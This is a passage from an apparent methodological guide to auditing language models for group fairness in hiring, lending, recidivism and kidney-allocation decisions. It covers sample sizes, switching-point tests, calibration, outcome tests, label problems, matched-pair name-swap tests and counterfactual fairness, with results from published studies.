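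An audit needs base rates more than 20 points apart, because Bell and colleagues found that with a smaller gap, many possible models nearly satisfy several criteria, within a tolerance of five points. They also found more such models with base rates of 40 and 50 per cent than with 10 and 20, so for the same gap, low base rates separate the criteria better. With 40 and 10 qualified people per hundred instead of 60 and 30, the worked example's equalized-odds model would have predictive values of 73 and 31 per cent. But ten qualified people are far too few to measure a true positive rate, so the evaluator would have to write many more files for group B.

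### How many files

A model that follows equalized odds will rarely produce exactly equal rates on a finite set of files. The usual formula for the uncertainty, set out by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two independent groups as

SE = √(s_A²/N_A + s_B²/N_B)

For yes-or-no decisions, s² is r(1 − r), where r is the rate. If both groups have a true positive rate of 0.8, s² is 0.16. Only qualified people count towards this rate, so the sample sizes are 60 and 30, not 100 and 100. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.16/60 + 0.16/30) = 0.089, and the 95 per cent interval is plus or minus 1.96 times that, or about 0.18.

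With 60 and 30 qualified people, the interval around zero is too wide to detect the gaps in true positive rate in the worked example. Demographic parity puts group B's rate 15 points above group A's, predictive parity puts it 13 points below, and both gaps fall inside the interval. With ten times as many files, the interval narrows to about plus or minus 5.5 points, and both gaps fall well outside it. Gaps in false positive rate are easier to detect with the original files. There are 40 and 70 unqualified people, so the interval is about plus or minus 16 points, and the predicted gaps are 20 and 23 points.

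Ten times as many files is more than the evaluator needs. About four and a half times the original number, or some 270 qualified people in one group and 135 in the other, gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the 13-point gap in true positive rates under predictive parity.

These figures assume that every file is an independent applicant. Twenty files written from one template aren't independent, because the model is likely to treat them alike. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related sets, and found that on one reading test they were three times as large as the naive ones. Running the same file repeatedly reduces only the error caused by randomness in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. He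 advises against lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, because that may change the behaviour under study.

The formula is also unreliable for small samples. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues with 100 cases, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. If the model selects every qualified person in a group, the formula gives that rate an interval of zero width. For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions.

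A small sample can suggest a violation that isn't there or hide a real one. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) shows cases where the measured gap for a small group looks like a violation but the interval around it is too wide to support one. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme the decisions about a group of a given size must be before a test can detect anything. As a simple illustration, suppose a model rejects half of all applicants. It will reject all four members of a group by chance one time in 16 (6.25 per cent), so even four rejections out of four are not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

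The opposite mistake is to treat failure to find a gap as proof that none exists. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) certify a model as fair when the interval on the disparity contains zero. That standard would be far too lenient for the 200 files of the worked example, where a model following demographic parity would pass a test for equal true positive rates about half the time, and one following predictive parity about three quarters of the time.

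It is safer to set a margin, such as five points, and conclude that two rates are equal only if the whole interval lies within it. This requires a large sample. Even if the measured gap were zero, the evaluator would need about 740 qualified people in group A and 370 in group B. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) gives a further reason not to rely on borderline results. It reran audits of the same models at different levels of numerical precision, which changed six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the five-point limit and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it.

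### Finding the switching point

Comparing rates cannot identify the single-threshold rule, so it is better to look for the cut-off directly. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) models a court that weighs the crimes it prevents by detaining people against the cost of detaining them. With no fairness constraint, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is at least c, the cost of one detention measured in crimes prevented. If the court must also equalize detention rates or false positive rates, the best rule has a separate cut-off for each group.

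This suggests a test which, like the changed-pool test below, is an original design. For applicants from one group, the evaluator states the chance of success in the file, varies it from 5 to 95 per cent while holding everything else constant, and records where the model's answer switches from no to yes. The evaluator then repeats this for the other group. If the model switches at the same point for both groups, such as 60 per cent, it is using one cut-off. The switching point reflects the costs of making a bad hire and missing a good one, so the prompt should describe those costs identically each time.

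Researchers who study human decisions have to infer such cut-offs. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) introduced the threshold test, which estimates each group's cut-off and spread of risk together, and applied it to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) objects that its estimates depend partly on the statistician's prior assumptions and the form of the model. An evaluator avoids that problem by stating the chance in the file.

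The results are harder to interpret when the switching points differ. Suppose applicants' chances are spread evenly from 20 to 100 per cent in group A and from 0 to 60 per cent in group B, which gives the same base rates as the worked example. If the model's cut-off for group A is 60 per cent, each rule requires the following cut-off for group B.

| Rule | Cut-off for group B |
|---|---|
| Single threshold | 60% |
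| Equal false positive rates | 39% |
| Equal true positive rates | 35% |
| Equal selection rates | 30% |

The single threshold is far from the other three, which are too close together for a test in steps of ten points to distinguish. The order matches what Hardt and colleagues found with American credit scores, where the cut-offs for equal opportunity lay between those for maximum profit and those for demographic parity.

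Two rules may not produce an ordinary switching point. One is equalized odds, when it involves random decisions between two cut-offs. The share of "yes" answers would then stay level between the cut-offs, whereas ordinary noise would make it rise steadily with the chance of success.

Predictive parity can require a model to reject strong candidates. If the model selects everyone in group B whose chance of being qualified is above 30 per cent, on average 45 per cent of those selected will be qualified. Group A's average is 60 per cent, so the model can bring its shortlist down to 45 only by leaving out strong candidates, for instance by taking everyone below 70 per cent and nobody above. Baumann, Hannák and Heitz proved in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022) that selecting the weakest members of one group is sometimes the best way to satisfy predictive parity.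 If the share of qualified people among the rejected must also be the same in both groups, this can rule out simple cut-offs, as *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) found for white borrowers in credit data. An evaluator should therefore test the whole range of chances and not stop at the first "yes".

A model might also treat a stated chance of 55 per cent as lower for someone in group B because few people in that group are qualified, which would look like a higher bar for the group. The evaluator should state in the prompt that the figure already accounts for group membership, and can ask the model for its own estimate as a check.

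Equal switching points do not distinguish a single threshold from formal equality, since both require the same decision when the stated chance of success is the same. To separate them, the evaluator can give two applicants the same record and make the chance of success depend on their group. For example, the evaluator might state in the prompt that people with this record succeed 70 per cent of the time in group A and 50 per cent in group B. A model with a single threshold of 60 per cent would accept the applicant from group A and reject the one from group B, while a model that follows formal equality would make the same decision for both.

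### Changing the pool around one applicant

When the model sees all the applicants together, the evaluator can keep one person's file the same and change the others. If the model applies a single threshold, formal equality, or a flat preference, its decision about that person should stay the same. If it equalizes some rate across groups, the decision may change, and the direction of the change shows which rate.

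One test case adds 100 clearly unqualified applicants to group B, where one person had narrowly missed the shortlist. To keep selecting half of each group, the model must now choose 100 people from group B instead of 50, so the cutoff drops and that person is selected. Equal opportunity requires no change, because none of the new applicants are qualified. Predictive parity requires none either, because it depends only on who is on the shortlist. Equal false positive rates do require a change, because the 14 unqualified people selected from group B in the worked example were 20 per cent of the group's unqualified applicants and are now 8 per cent.

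If we add candidates to group B who are almost certain to succeed, the model will select them all, which raises the group's selection rate and true positive rate. A model that equalizes either rate across groups must then set a higher threshold for the rest of group B. The added candidates also raise the predictive value of group B's shortlist, so under predictive parity the model can accept weaker candidates from that group.

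| Rate the model equalizes | Chance of selection after adding hopeless applicants | Chance of selection after adding near-certain successes |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Rises | Falls |
| True positive rate | No change | Falls |
| False positive rate | Rises | No change |
| Predictive value | No change | Rises |
| None (single threshold, formal equality or flat preference) | No change | No change |

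These predictions assume that the model keeps its threshold for group A fixed. It could restore equality by moving that threshold instead, so the evaluator should track a borderline applicant in each group. The test must also let the model select any number of applicants. If there are only 20 places, applicants who are almost certain to succeed will take some of them, and a borderline applicant will be rejected under any rule.

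A simpler possible explanation is that a borderline candidate looks better beside 100 hopeless ones, whatever group they belong to. The evaluator can check this by adding the same applicants to group A instead. If the borderline candidate in group B still benefits, the model is responding to the contrast. A model equalizing selection rates would lower the bar for group A or raise it for group B.

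The table below shows which rules each manipulation can separate. The second row uses unequal information instead of unequal base rates, as in the earlier example where 50 per cent of each group was qualified.

| Manipulation | Rules it separates | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Different base rates, with informative but imperfect files | Equalized odds, demographic parity and predictive parity from one another | Which rate stays equal |
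| Equal base rates, with more informative files for one group | Single threshold from equalized odds | Whether error rates differ |
| Stated chance varied from low to high | Single threshold from separate cut-offs | Whether both groups have the same switching point |
| Same file, with a stated chance that depends on the group | Single threshold from formal equality | Whether the decision differs by group |
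| The two groups' distributions swapped | Equalizing cut-offs from a flat preference | Whether the cut-offs swap too |
| Hopeless applicants added to one group | Demographic parity from equal opportunity and from predictive parity | Whether a borderline member of that group gains |
| Near-certain successes added to one group | Equal opportunity from predictive parity | Whether a borderline member of that group loses or gains |
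| Same groups, with a task in which membership is relevant | Context-dependent treatment from formal equality | Whether group membership matters only in that task |
| Same files, reworded and reordered | Any stable rule from no stable rule | Whether the decisions hold |

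## Scoring decisions against known outcomes

An evaluator can test a model on historical records with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers repaid or failed to repay. The evaluator hides the outcomes, asks the model for a decision on each record, and compares the decisions with what happened. Historical records reflect the people a lender or employer deals with, while invented files may not, but invented files let the evaluator choose the base rates.

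### From records to gaps

The first step is to turn each record into text. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduced folktexts, a software package that does this for US census records. Each prompt gives the population (US residents surveyed in 2018), the person's details in short bulleted sentences, and a question with two possible answers. Naming the population matters because people with the same details can have different chances of an outcome in different places, so one set of scores cannot in general be calibrated to every place.

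Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025), in *Accept or Deny?*, gave ten open models the same loan applications in several formats, from labelled fields to ordinary sentences. The format affected both the models' accuracy and the gaps between men and women, so an evaluator should use the lender's own format and try at least one other.

Running the records with and without the person's group also helps. Removing that field leaves some clues to the group, but they can be weak. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, removed race and sex from the COMPAS records and predicted race from a language model's outputs with a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

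In many public datasets, the task is to forecast an outcome, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000, rather than to make a decision. A model might predict that a defendant will probably not reoffend and still recommend detention, so the evaluator should ask for both a forecast and a decision on the same records.

The evaluator can compute every yes-or-no criterion from four counts per group: the people with the outcome whom the model selected, those with the outcome whom it rejected, and the same two counts for people without the outcome. To get confidence intervals for the gaps between groups, the evaluator can resample people with replacement a few thousand times and recompute all the gaps each time. Resampling people rather than individual answers keeps repeated answers about the same person together.

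A study should report the sign of each gap as well as its size. In the earlier worked example, demographic parity and predictive parity produced false positive gaps of similar size in opposite directions, so absolute gaps alone would hardly distinguish them. With several groups, Xian and colleagues take the largest difference between any two, which also hides the direction. This maximum tends to grow with the number of groups, because a large difference is more likely to arise by chance when there are more pairs.

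What gaps should each candidate rule produce? With historical records the evaluator cannot set the base rates, but can simulate the rules:

1. Train a conventional statistical model on half of the records.
2. Use it to estimate each remaining person's chance of the outcome.
3. Apply each rule to those estimates, for example one cut-off for everybody, or separate cut-offs that equalize selection rates.
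4. Adjust each simulated rule so that it selects as many people as the language model did.
5. Compare the language model's gaps with those of each simulated rule.

A single favoured metric can't do this job, because one cut-off may itself produce a large gap on those records.

### Testing calibration

Calibration needs probabilities, which an evaluator can read from the model's next-token probabilities (a token is a word or word fragment) or get by asking for a number between 0 and 1. For the first method, with answer options A and B, folktexts computes

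score = P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)]

It then swaps the order of the options and averages the two scores, because language models tend to favour certain positions. Some companies reveal probabilities for only the most likely tokens (20 for GPT-4o when Xian and colleagues used it), and others reveal none. When the needed probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the answers.

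Cruz and colleagues tried both methods on 17 models, using five prediction tasks. The main task was to predict from ten characteristics whether each of 160,000 people earned more than $50,000. To measure calibration error, they sorted people into ten bands by score and took the difference in each band between the average score and the share of people who had the outcome. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more people, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an error of zero. In the table below, "tuned" models have had further training to follow instructions, unlike "base" models.

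| Model | Error using token probabilities | Error when asked for a number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (tuned) | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (tuned) | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Mixtral 8x22B (base) | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 70B (tuned) | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B (base) | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Yi 34B (tuned) | 0.19 | 0.22 |

A conventional model trained on 1.5 million census records had an error of 0.00.

When scores were taken from token probabilities, base models gave scores bunched around 0.5, which understated how predictable income is. Tuned models often gave scores near 0 or 1 and were overconfident. The two versions of Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well, but the base version was underconfident by 7 points and the tuned version overconfident by 22. Asking the models to state a number instead improved calibration for most tuned models but made them slightly worse at ranking people. The effect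 on base models was mixed.

These models are from 2024, and current ones may not have the same errors. But if an evaluator checks only a tuned model's token probabilities and finds bad calibration, the method of asking may be the cause. If a loan officer will see a number that the model writes, the audit should test that number.

Cruz and colleagues also checked calibration by race. The tuned Mixtral 8x22B and Yi 34B had the largest gaps. For the same true chance of a high income, they scored Black people on average 0.17 and 0.13 lower than Asian people. The other models had much smaller gaps, and some base models scored Black people too high. A lender applying one cut-off to the Mixtral scores would, without intending to, require Black applicants to have a higher true chance of a high income than Asian applicants.

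The 2025 and 2026 tests of language models described below report selection rates and error rates, but none reports the models' calibration by group. Xian and colleagues refitted the models' probabilities to labelled data before using them. This is sensible for building a classifier, but it means their baseline does not show how the original models decide.

The usual measure of calibration error is misleading for small groups. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is tested on 1,000 people, spread evenly over the ten bands. In a band where half the people have the outcome, the observed share will typically differ from the true one by about four points by chance. The measure ignores whether each difference is positive or negative, so these differences don't cancel out. A smaller group will therefore look worse calibrated than a larger one even when the model is equally well calibrated for both.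 Reporting signed differences with uncertainty intervals avoids this problem.

Whether scores are calibrated also depends on the choice of groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects to the common claim that calibration by race makes a score "mean the same thing" for everyone. Each person belongs to many groups, and scores that are calibrated by race may be miscalibrated by sex or age. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every possible group, because the people an imperfect predictor gets wrong could always be defined as a group. Hu objects mainly to what philosophers infer about individuals, but the argument also implies that auditors should say which groups they tested.

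A calibration test also helps explain an apparent double standard. If the model's decision switches at the same probability for both groups, but its probabilities are too low for group B, it is applying one cut-off to skewed estimates. If its probabilities are accurate but its decision switches at a different probability for each group, it is using separate cut-offs. The two faults can also cancel out, as when a model underestimates group B's probabilities by ten percentage points and sets group B's cut-off ten points lower. This reasoning assumes that the model bases its decision on the probability it states, which is not guaranteed.

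### Income, recidivism and loans

In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on public records without examples, alongside conventional models trained on the same data. They reported absolute gaps in selection rate and true positive rate. They also reported the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, from which the false positive gap can be calculated. The favourable prediction is a high income or no reoffending, so a true positive in the recidivism rows is a person correctly predicted not to reoffend.

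| Task and groups | Model | Selection rate gap | True positive gap | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | Conventional | 18 points | 10 | 8 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 26 | 18 | 16 |
| Recidivism, by sex | Conventional | 28 | 22 | 30 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 24 | 15 | 22 |
| Recidivism, by race | Conventional | 29 | 24 | 28 |
| | GPT-4o mini | 61 | 78 | 47 |

The last row rules out demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds by a wide margin. It also doesn't look like the result of applying one cut-off to accurate estimates. The conventional models roughly follow that rule, and their true positive gap was less than a third as large, with almost the same accuracy (65 per cent, against 64 for GPT-4o mini). GPT-4o mini could still have applied one cut-off to estimates heavily skewed by race, or a different cut-off for each race. Li and colleagues measured neither calibration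 nor predictive parity, so their figures don't show which it did.

When the same defendants were grouped by sex, the same model's gaps were slightly smaller than the conventional models'. Those gaps rule out the equal-rate criteria but fit a single cut-off reasonably well. A finding about how a model treats race therefore doesn't carry over to sex, even within one dataset.

Larger models didn't necessarily have smaller gaps between groups. When predicting income, GPT-5 was 83 per cent accurate, close to the conventional models' 85 per cent, but its true positive rates for men and women differed by 32 percentage points, compared with 10 for the conventional models.

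Li and colleagues also found that the way researchers build a test set can shrink the gaps. They compared random samples of 512 people with samples in which both groups and both outcomes were equally common. On average, the selection-rate gap was 138 per cent larger in the random samples. This is expected because the balanced samples give both groups a base rate of 50 per cent, which removes the difference in base rates that an audit needs. The true positive rate gap was also larger, by 50 per cent, which is more surprising, since the rate among high-earning women shouldn't depend on how many of them are in the sample. Chance may explain part of this increase, because a random sample has few high earners from the smaller group and noise inflates absolute gaps.

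The loan study by Azime and colleagues shows that a small dataset can support only limited conclusions. They measured selection rates and true positive rates by gender on records from Ghana, Germany and the United States, but not false positive rates, predictive values or calibration. With the default format, four of the ten models had no gender gaps on the American records. This is weak evidence of fairness, because a model that approves or refuses everybody also has no gaps, and they report that the models often did one or the other.

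The largest true positive gap for any language model in that format was 17 points, for Gemma 2 27B on the American records. That gap doesn't rule out equal opportunity, because the test set had only about 290 people and Azime and colleagues' random-guessing baseline had a gap of 35 points on the same records.

Some models may have no stable rule on such tasks. *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* gives an example in which a language model reasoned twice about the same defendant. It treated his race as a sign of higher risk in one response and rated him high-risk, but treated race as neutral in the other and rated him low-risk. Taking a majority vote over 32 answers did not reliably help, and in a test on flagging toxic comments it widened one of the gaps between religions. The study measured true and false positive rates but not selection-rate gaps or calibration. Its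 results rule out equalized odds for the small Llama model tested on COMPAS and are a reason to audit whatever voting scheme the user will run.

### Hiring and kidney allocation

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models with Match Score, Eightfold's purpose-built model, on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. Eightfold sells hiring software, and all the researchers worked there. They removed names and other personal details from the CVs, asked each model for a score, and counted a candidate as selected if the score was at or above that model's median.

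Match Score predicted success better than the language models did. It scored a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 85 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for the best language models. Its selection rates also varied less by race. The lowest was 96 per cent of the highest, compared with at most 81 per cent for the language models. GPT-4o selected 77 per cent of Asian candidates, 69 per cent of white candidates, 66 per cent of Black candidates and 59 per cent of Native American candidates, but its rates for men and women were almost identical.

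These numbers are strong evidence against demographic parity by race for the language models, even though the ratio compares the extremes among seven groups. They rule out little else. Anzenberg and colleagues knew which candidates had succeeded, so they could have reported base rates, error rates and calibration for each group, but they gave only selection rates. They mistakenly liken gaps in these rates to equal opportunity differences, which concern only the candidates who succeeded. GPT-4o's unequal selection could reflect a single cut-off if success rates differed by race, but it would need another explanation if they didn't. Match Score's near-equal selection rates are just as ambiguous.

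Kidney allocation is even harder to score because there may be no correct answer. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to allocate 20 donated kidneys, each to one of 15 medically compatible candidates from real US waiting lists. The models repeated each choice 15 times, with the candidates in three different orders. The researchers checked whether each ethnic group received kidneys in proportion to its share of candidates, a form of demographic parity. They had no data on outcomes such as survival, so they could not test error rates, predictive parity or calibration.

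| Ethnicity | Proportional share of 300 choices | GPT-4o, all information | GPT-4o, without blood type, height and weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 123 | 120 | 54 |
| Black | 90 | 95 | 115 |
| Hispanic | 60 | 59 | 106 |
| Asian | 25 | 22 | 25 |

GPT-4o matched the proportional shares almost exactly when it had all the information, but its shares moved far from proportional when Murray and colleagues removed the medical details about the same candidates. Demographic parity would have kept the shares proportional in both cases, so the close match does not show that the model was applying it. The model also couldn't have tracked its shares across decisions, since each prompt contained only one kidney.

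The 300 choices involved only 20 kidneys, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. White recipients would fall from 120 to 54 if the model switched four or five kidneys from white recipients to others in every repetition. The response format also mattered. GPT-4o's first choices were proportional, but when Murray and colleagues asked for a full ranking, with 14 points for first place and none for last, Hispanic candidates averaged 7.7 points and white candidates 6.5, even when the model had all the information.

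### Outcome tests

An older method from lending, the outcome test, needs only the outcomes of people who were approved. The economist Gary Becker reasoned that if a bank holds one group to a stricter standard, the members of that group who get loans should turn out to be better borrowers. The test therefore compares repayment, or profit, between groups of approved borrowers.

As the earlier bank example showed, a single cut-off can produce different repayment rates in different groups. Repayment rates can also be equal when a bank holds one group to a stricter standard. Suppose it approves 100 people from group A with a 50 per cent chance of repaying and 100 with a 90 per cent chance. From group B, it approves 100 with a 65 per cent chance and 100 with a 75 per cent chance, but rejects everyone with a 60 per cent chance. About 70 per cent of borrowers in each group repay, even though the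 bank rejected applicants from group B who were more likely to repay than some it accepted from group A.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids this problem by comparing profits. It examines 79,251 personal loans from an American online lending platform that sets interest rates automatically. If the platform charged each borrower a rate that matched their risk, every loan should have the same expected return, so average returns should be equal across groups even if default rates differ. Instead, loans to women returned 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3 per cent. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent, against 8.3 to 8.8 per cent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Relative to their risk, women paid too much and Black borrowers too little.

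The platform did seek higher returns from riskier borrowers, but this doesn't explain the gaps, because men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups and their loans should have returned more. Coots and colleagues also considered whether some groups shopped around more for good offers, and estimated that the gaps would remain if everyone had accepted the first offer.

The most likely cause was miscalibration. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute on the same information, which did not include race or sex. The substitute underestimated how often Black borrowers defaulted and slightly overestimated how often women did. The platform's interest rates showed the same pattern. At any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

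In this case, formal equality conflicts with the single-threshold rule in a real business. The platform ignored group membership, as formal equality requires, and so priced equal risks differently. Adding race and sex to the substitute model fixed its calibration. Using that model would also have cut approvals of Black applicants by three percentage points and raised approvals of women by 1.5 points, but it would be illegal under US lending law.

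The audit tested prices but not approvals, so it would miss a lender that turned away qualified minority applicants at random and then charged the rest fairly. The researchers also had to infer race from surnames and addresses, and sex from first names.

A language model that only approves or refuses loans doesn't set interest rates, so the problem with averages returns. The evaluator can reduce it by comparing repayment rates among only the riskiest approved borrowers in each group, say the tenth the model considered riskiest, since they are closest to the cut-off. If the model does set interest rates, old repayment records are an imperfect guide, because a borrower who repaid at 8 per cent might have defaulted at 15.

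### Problems with the labels

A lender learns whether an applicant would repay only by lending to them. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 600 in A and 500 in B would repay. A lender that is stricter with group B funds 700 people from A, of whom 490 repay, and 300 from B, of whom 240 repay. The records then show base rates of 70 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B, reversing the true order. An evaluator who relied on these rates would predict the wrong pattern for almost every rule.

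To correct for the missing outcomes of refused applicants, the evaluator can give more weight to funded applicants who resemble those the lender usually refused. If the lender funded one in four applicants of some type, each funded applicant of that type counts four times. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) sets out the conditions for this kind of correction. The records must include everything that affects both the past decision and the outcome, and every type of person must have had some chance of receiving the decision in question. The second condition fails if the lender refused everyone below a certain credit score.

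Past decisions can also change the outcome. In child welfare, an investigation may prevent the harm it was meant to detect, so a child who was at high risk appears in the records as safe. The evaluator must use cases where nobody intervened to estimate what would have happened without intervention.

Evaluators can't rely on a language model to account for this when it writes the analysis. Zhang and Coston tested 11 models on such problems. Without guidance, none of the initial six wrote suitable code for the child-welfare or healthcare tasks, and five newer models did so in 23 per cent of responses for child welfare and 2 per cent for healthcare. When the prompt spelled out the target, the assumption and the procedure, the success rate was 99 to 100 per cent.

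The recorded outcome can also be a poor stand-in for the one that matters, as new arrests are for new crimes. Zhang and Coston describe a widely used healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a measure of their needs. Its cost predictions seemed well calibrated by race, but Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. An audit against recorded costs would have missed this disparity.

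Eightfold's labels have a similar weakness. They count a candidate as successful if the employer offered an interview or a job, so they reflect recruiters' choices, not job performance. A model that copied biased recruiters exactly would predict these labels perfectly and so satisfy equalized odds. If the recruiters could see Match Score when they chose, the labels would also be biased in its favour. The best safeguard is to repeat the audit with another outcome, such as performance after a year, and check whether the verdict changes.

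Finally, a model may have seen the outcomes during training. Language models learn from text collected across the internet, and the COMPAS records have been public since 2016 and the older income dataset since the 1990s. A model that had memorised individual outcomes would look like a near-perfect predictor, and the test could no longer separate the criteria. GPT-4o mini's 64 per cent accuracy on COMPAS suggests that it had not memorised many outcomes. An evaluator can check more directly by giving the model part of a record and asking it to complete the rest exactly, or by changing details that shouldn't matter and seeing whether accuracy falls. Using private records, or outcomes from after the model's training ended, avoids most of the problem.

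## Changing only the group

A matched-pair test avoids the problems with labels because the evaluator doesn't need to know who turned out to be qualified. The evaluator gives the model two files that differ only in a signal of group membership and compares the decisions. Economists have long tested employers this way. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes an experiment published in 2004 in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out fictitious job applications. Applications with distinctively white names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. The method suits language models better than employers because an evaluator can start a new conversation for each file, so the model has no record of the first CV when it assesses the second.

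### Running the test

1. Write a file that the model might plausibly accept or reject. If it would accept the file under any name, the pair reveals nothing.
2. Make two copies and add a signal of group A to one and of group B to the other.
3. Submit each copy in a separate conversation, with the same prompt, and record the decision.
4. Repeat this with many files and many names, so that no single job or name drives the result.
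5. Count the pairs by their two decisions.

Suppose 1,000 pairs come out as follows.

| | B's copy accepted | B's copy rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A's copy accepted | 400 | 45 |
| A's copy rejected | 25 | 530 |

The callback gap is A's acceptance rate minus B's, or 44.5 − 42.5 = 2 percentage points. The 930 pairs with matching decisions cancel out, so the gap depends only on the other 70, the discordant pairs. If group membership has no effect, each discordant pair is equally likely to favour A or B. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split departs from that. With b pairs favouring A and c favouring B, the statistic is

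χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Here the test statistic is 19²/70, or about 5.2. By chance alone it would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so the gap is statistically significant. If the evaluator had compared 1,000 files from A with 1,000 unrelated files from B, the margin of error would have been more than four points, and a two-point gap could not have been distinguished from chance. *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes a study that had this problem. Ratios of selection rates were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, but matched applications showed that 11 models rated women and minorities slightly higher than white men.

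Pairs that share a job posting aren't independent, just as files written from one template aren't. The evaluator should therefore resample whole postings to estimate the margin of error, as Gao and colleagues did.

The 25 pairs that favoured B might reflect a preference for B in certain jobs, a reaction to particular names, or randomness, since identical requests can get different answers. Control pairs, which use two names from the same group, show how many decisions change for reasons unrelated to group.

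### Choosing the signal

Names look natural on an application, but they signal more than race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports that four models identified the intended race of every name in its test set. One model also associated 93 per cent of the Black-coded names with lower social status, while another associated none of them with it. No model made that association for a white-coded name. A gap in how a model treats applications with Black-coded and white-coded names could therefore be a response to class.

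An explicit label such as "a Black woman" is clearer, but it looks odd in a job application and may reveal to the model that it is being tested. The choice of signal can also affect the result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled users' race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit labels in 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They measured how each signal shifted three models' answers. The shifts for Black and white users were almost identical under the same type of signal, with a correlation of 0.98, but the correlation for the same group under different types of signal was only 0.66. In legal advice, some signals made GPT-5.2 look more favourable to Black users and others less favourable. An evaluator should use at least two kinds of signal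 and report each result separately.

### Why a new name is not a new life

A matched-pair test may seem to show how the model would have treated the same person if they had belonged to the other group. That is the idea behind counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Counterfactual Fairness*. In the notation used earlier, it requires

P(D_A = 1 | file, group A) = P(D_B = 1 | file, group A)

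where D_A is the decision about the person as a member of group A, and D_B is the decision they would have received if they had belonged to group B and everything that group membership causes had changed as well. Working this out takes three steps. The evaluator uses the file to estimate the traits that group membership does not affect, then changes the group and recalculates the rest of the file from a causal model, and finally runs the decision on the new file. A name swap leaves the rest of the file as it was.

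Kusner and colleagues illustrate the difference with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one group prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. As an invented example, suppose a driver's liking for red equals their aggressiveness, plus 2 if they belong to group B. An insurer that can't observe aggressiveness can estimate it from the liking for red by subtracting 2 for members of group B. A driver in group A with an aggressiveness of 5 has a liking for red of 5. In group B, their liking would have been 7, and the insurer would still have estimated their aggressiveness at 5. The insurer is counterfactually fair, but it fails a matched-pair test, because if the evaluator changes only the group and leaves the liking at 5, the estimate drops from 5 to 3.

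A second insurer gets the opposite result. It ignores group and sets prices by how much a driver likes red, so it passes the matched-pair test. But it isn't counterfactually fair, because the same driver would have paid more as a member of group B.

For people, it's often unclear what the changed file should contain. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) imagine a Black defendant called Bob and ask which world is the one where he is white. He might have been born to white parents, or his parents might have been born to white parents, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) likewise argues that the criterion has no definite meaning until someone chooses which alternative worlds to compare.

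Counterfactual fairness can coincide with a group criterion, depending on how the data arose. Anthis and Veitch prove that if race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits one, a predictor is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity. In other settings, the matching criterion is equalized odds or a form of calibration. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) makes a broader claim, which *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects. None of these results applies to the matched-pair test, which measures only the direct effect of the signal.

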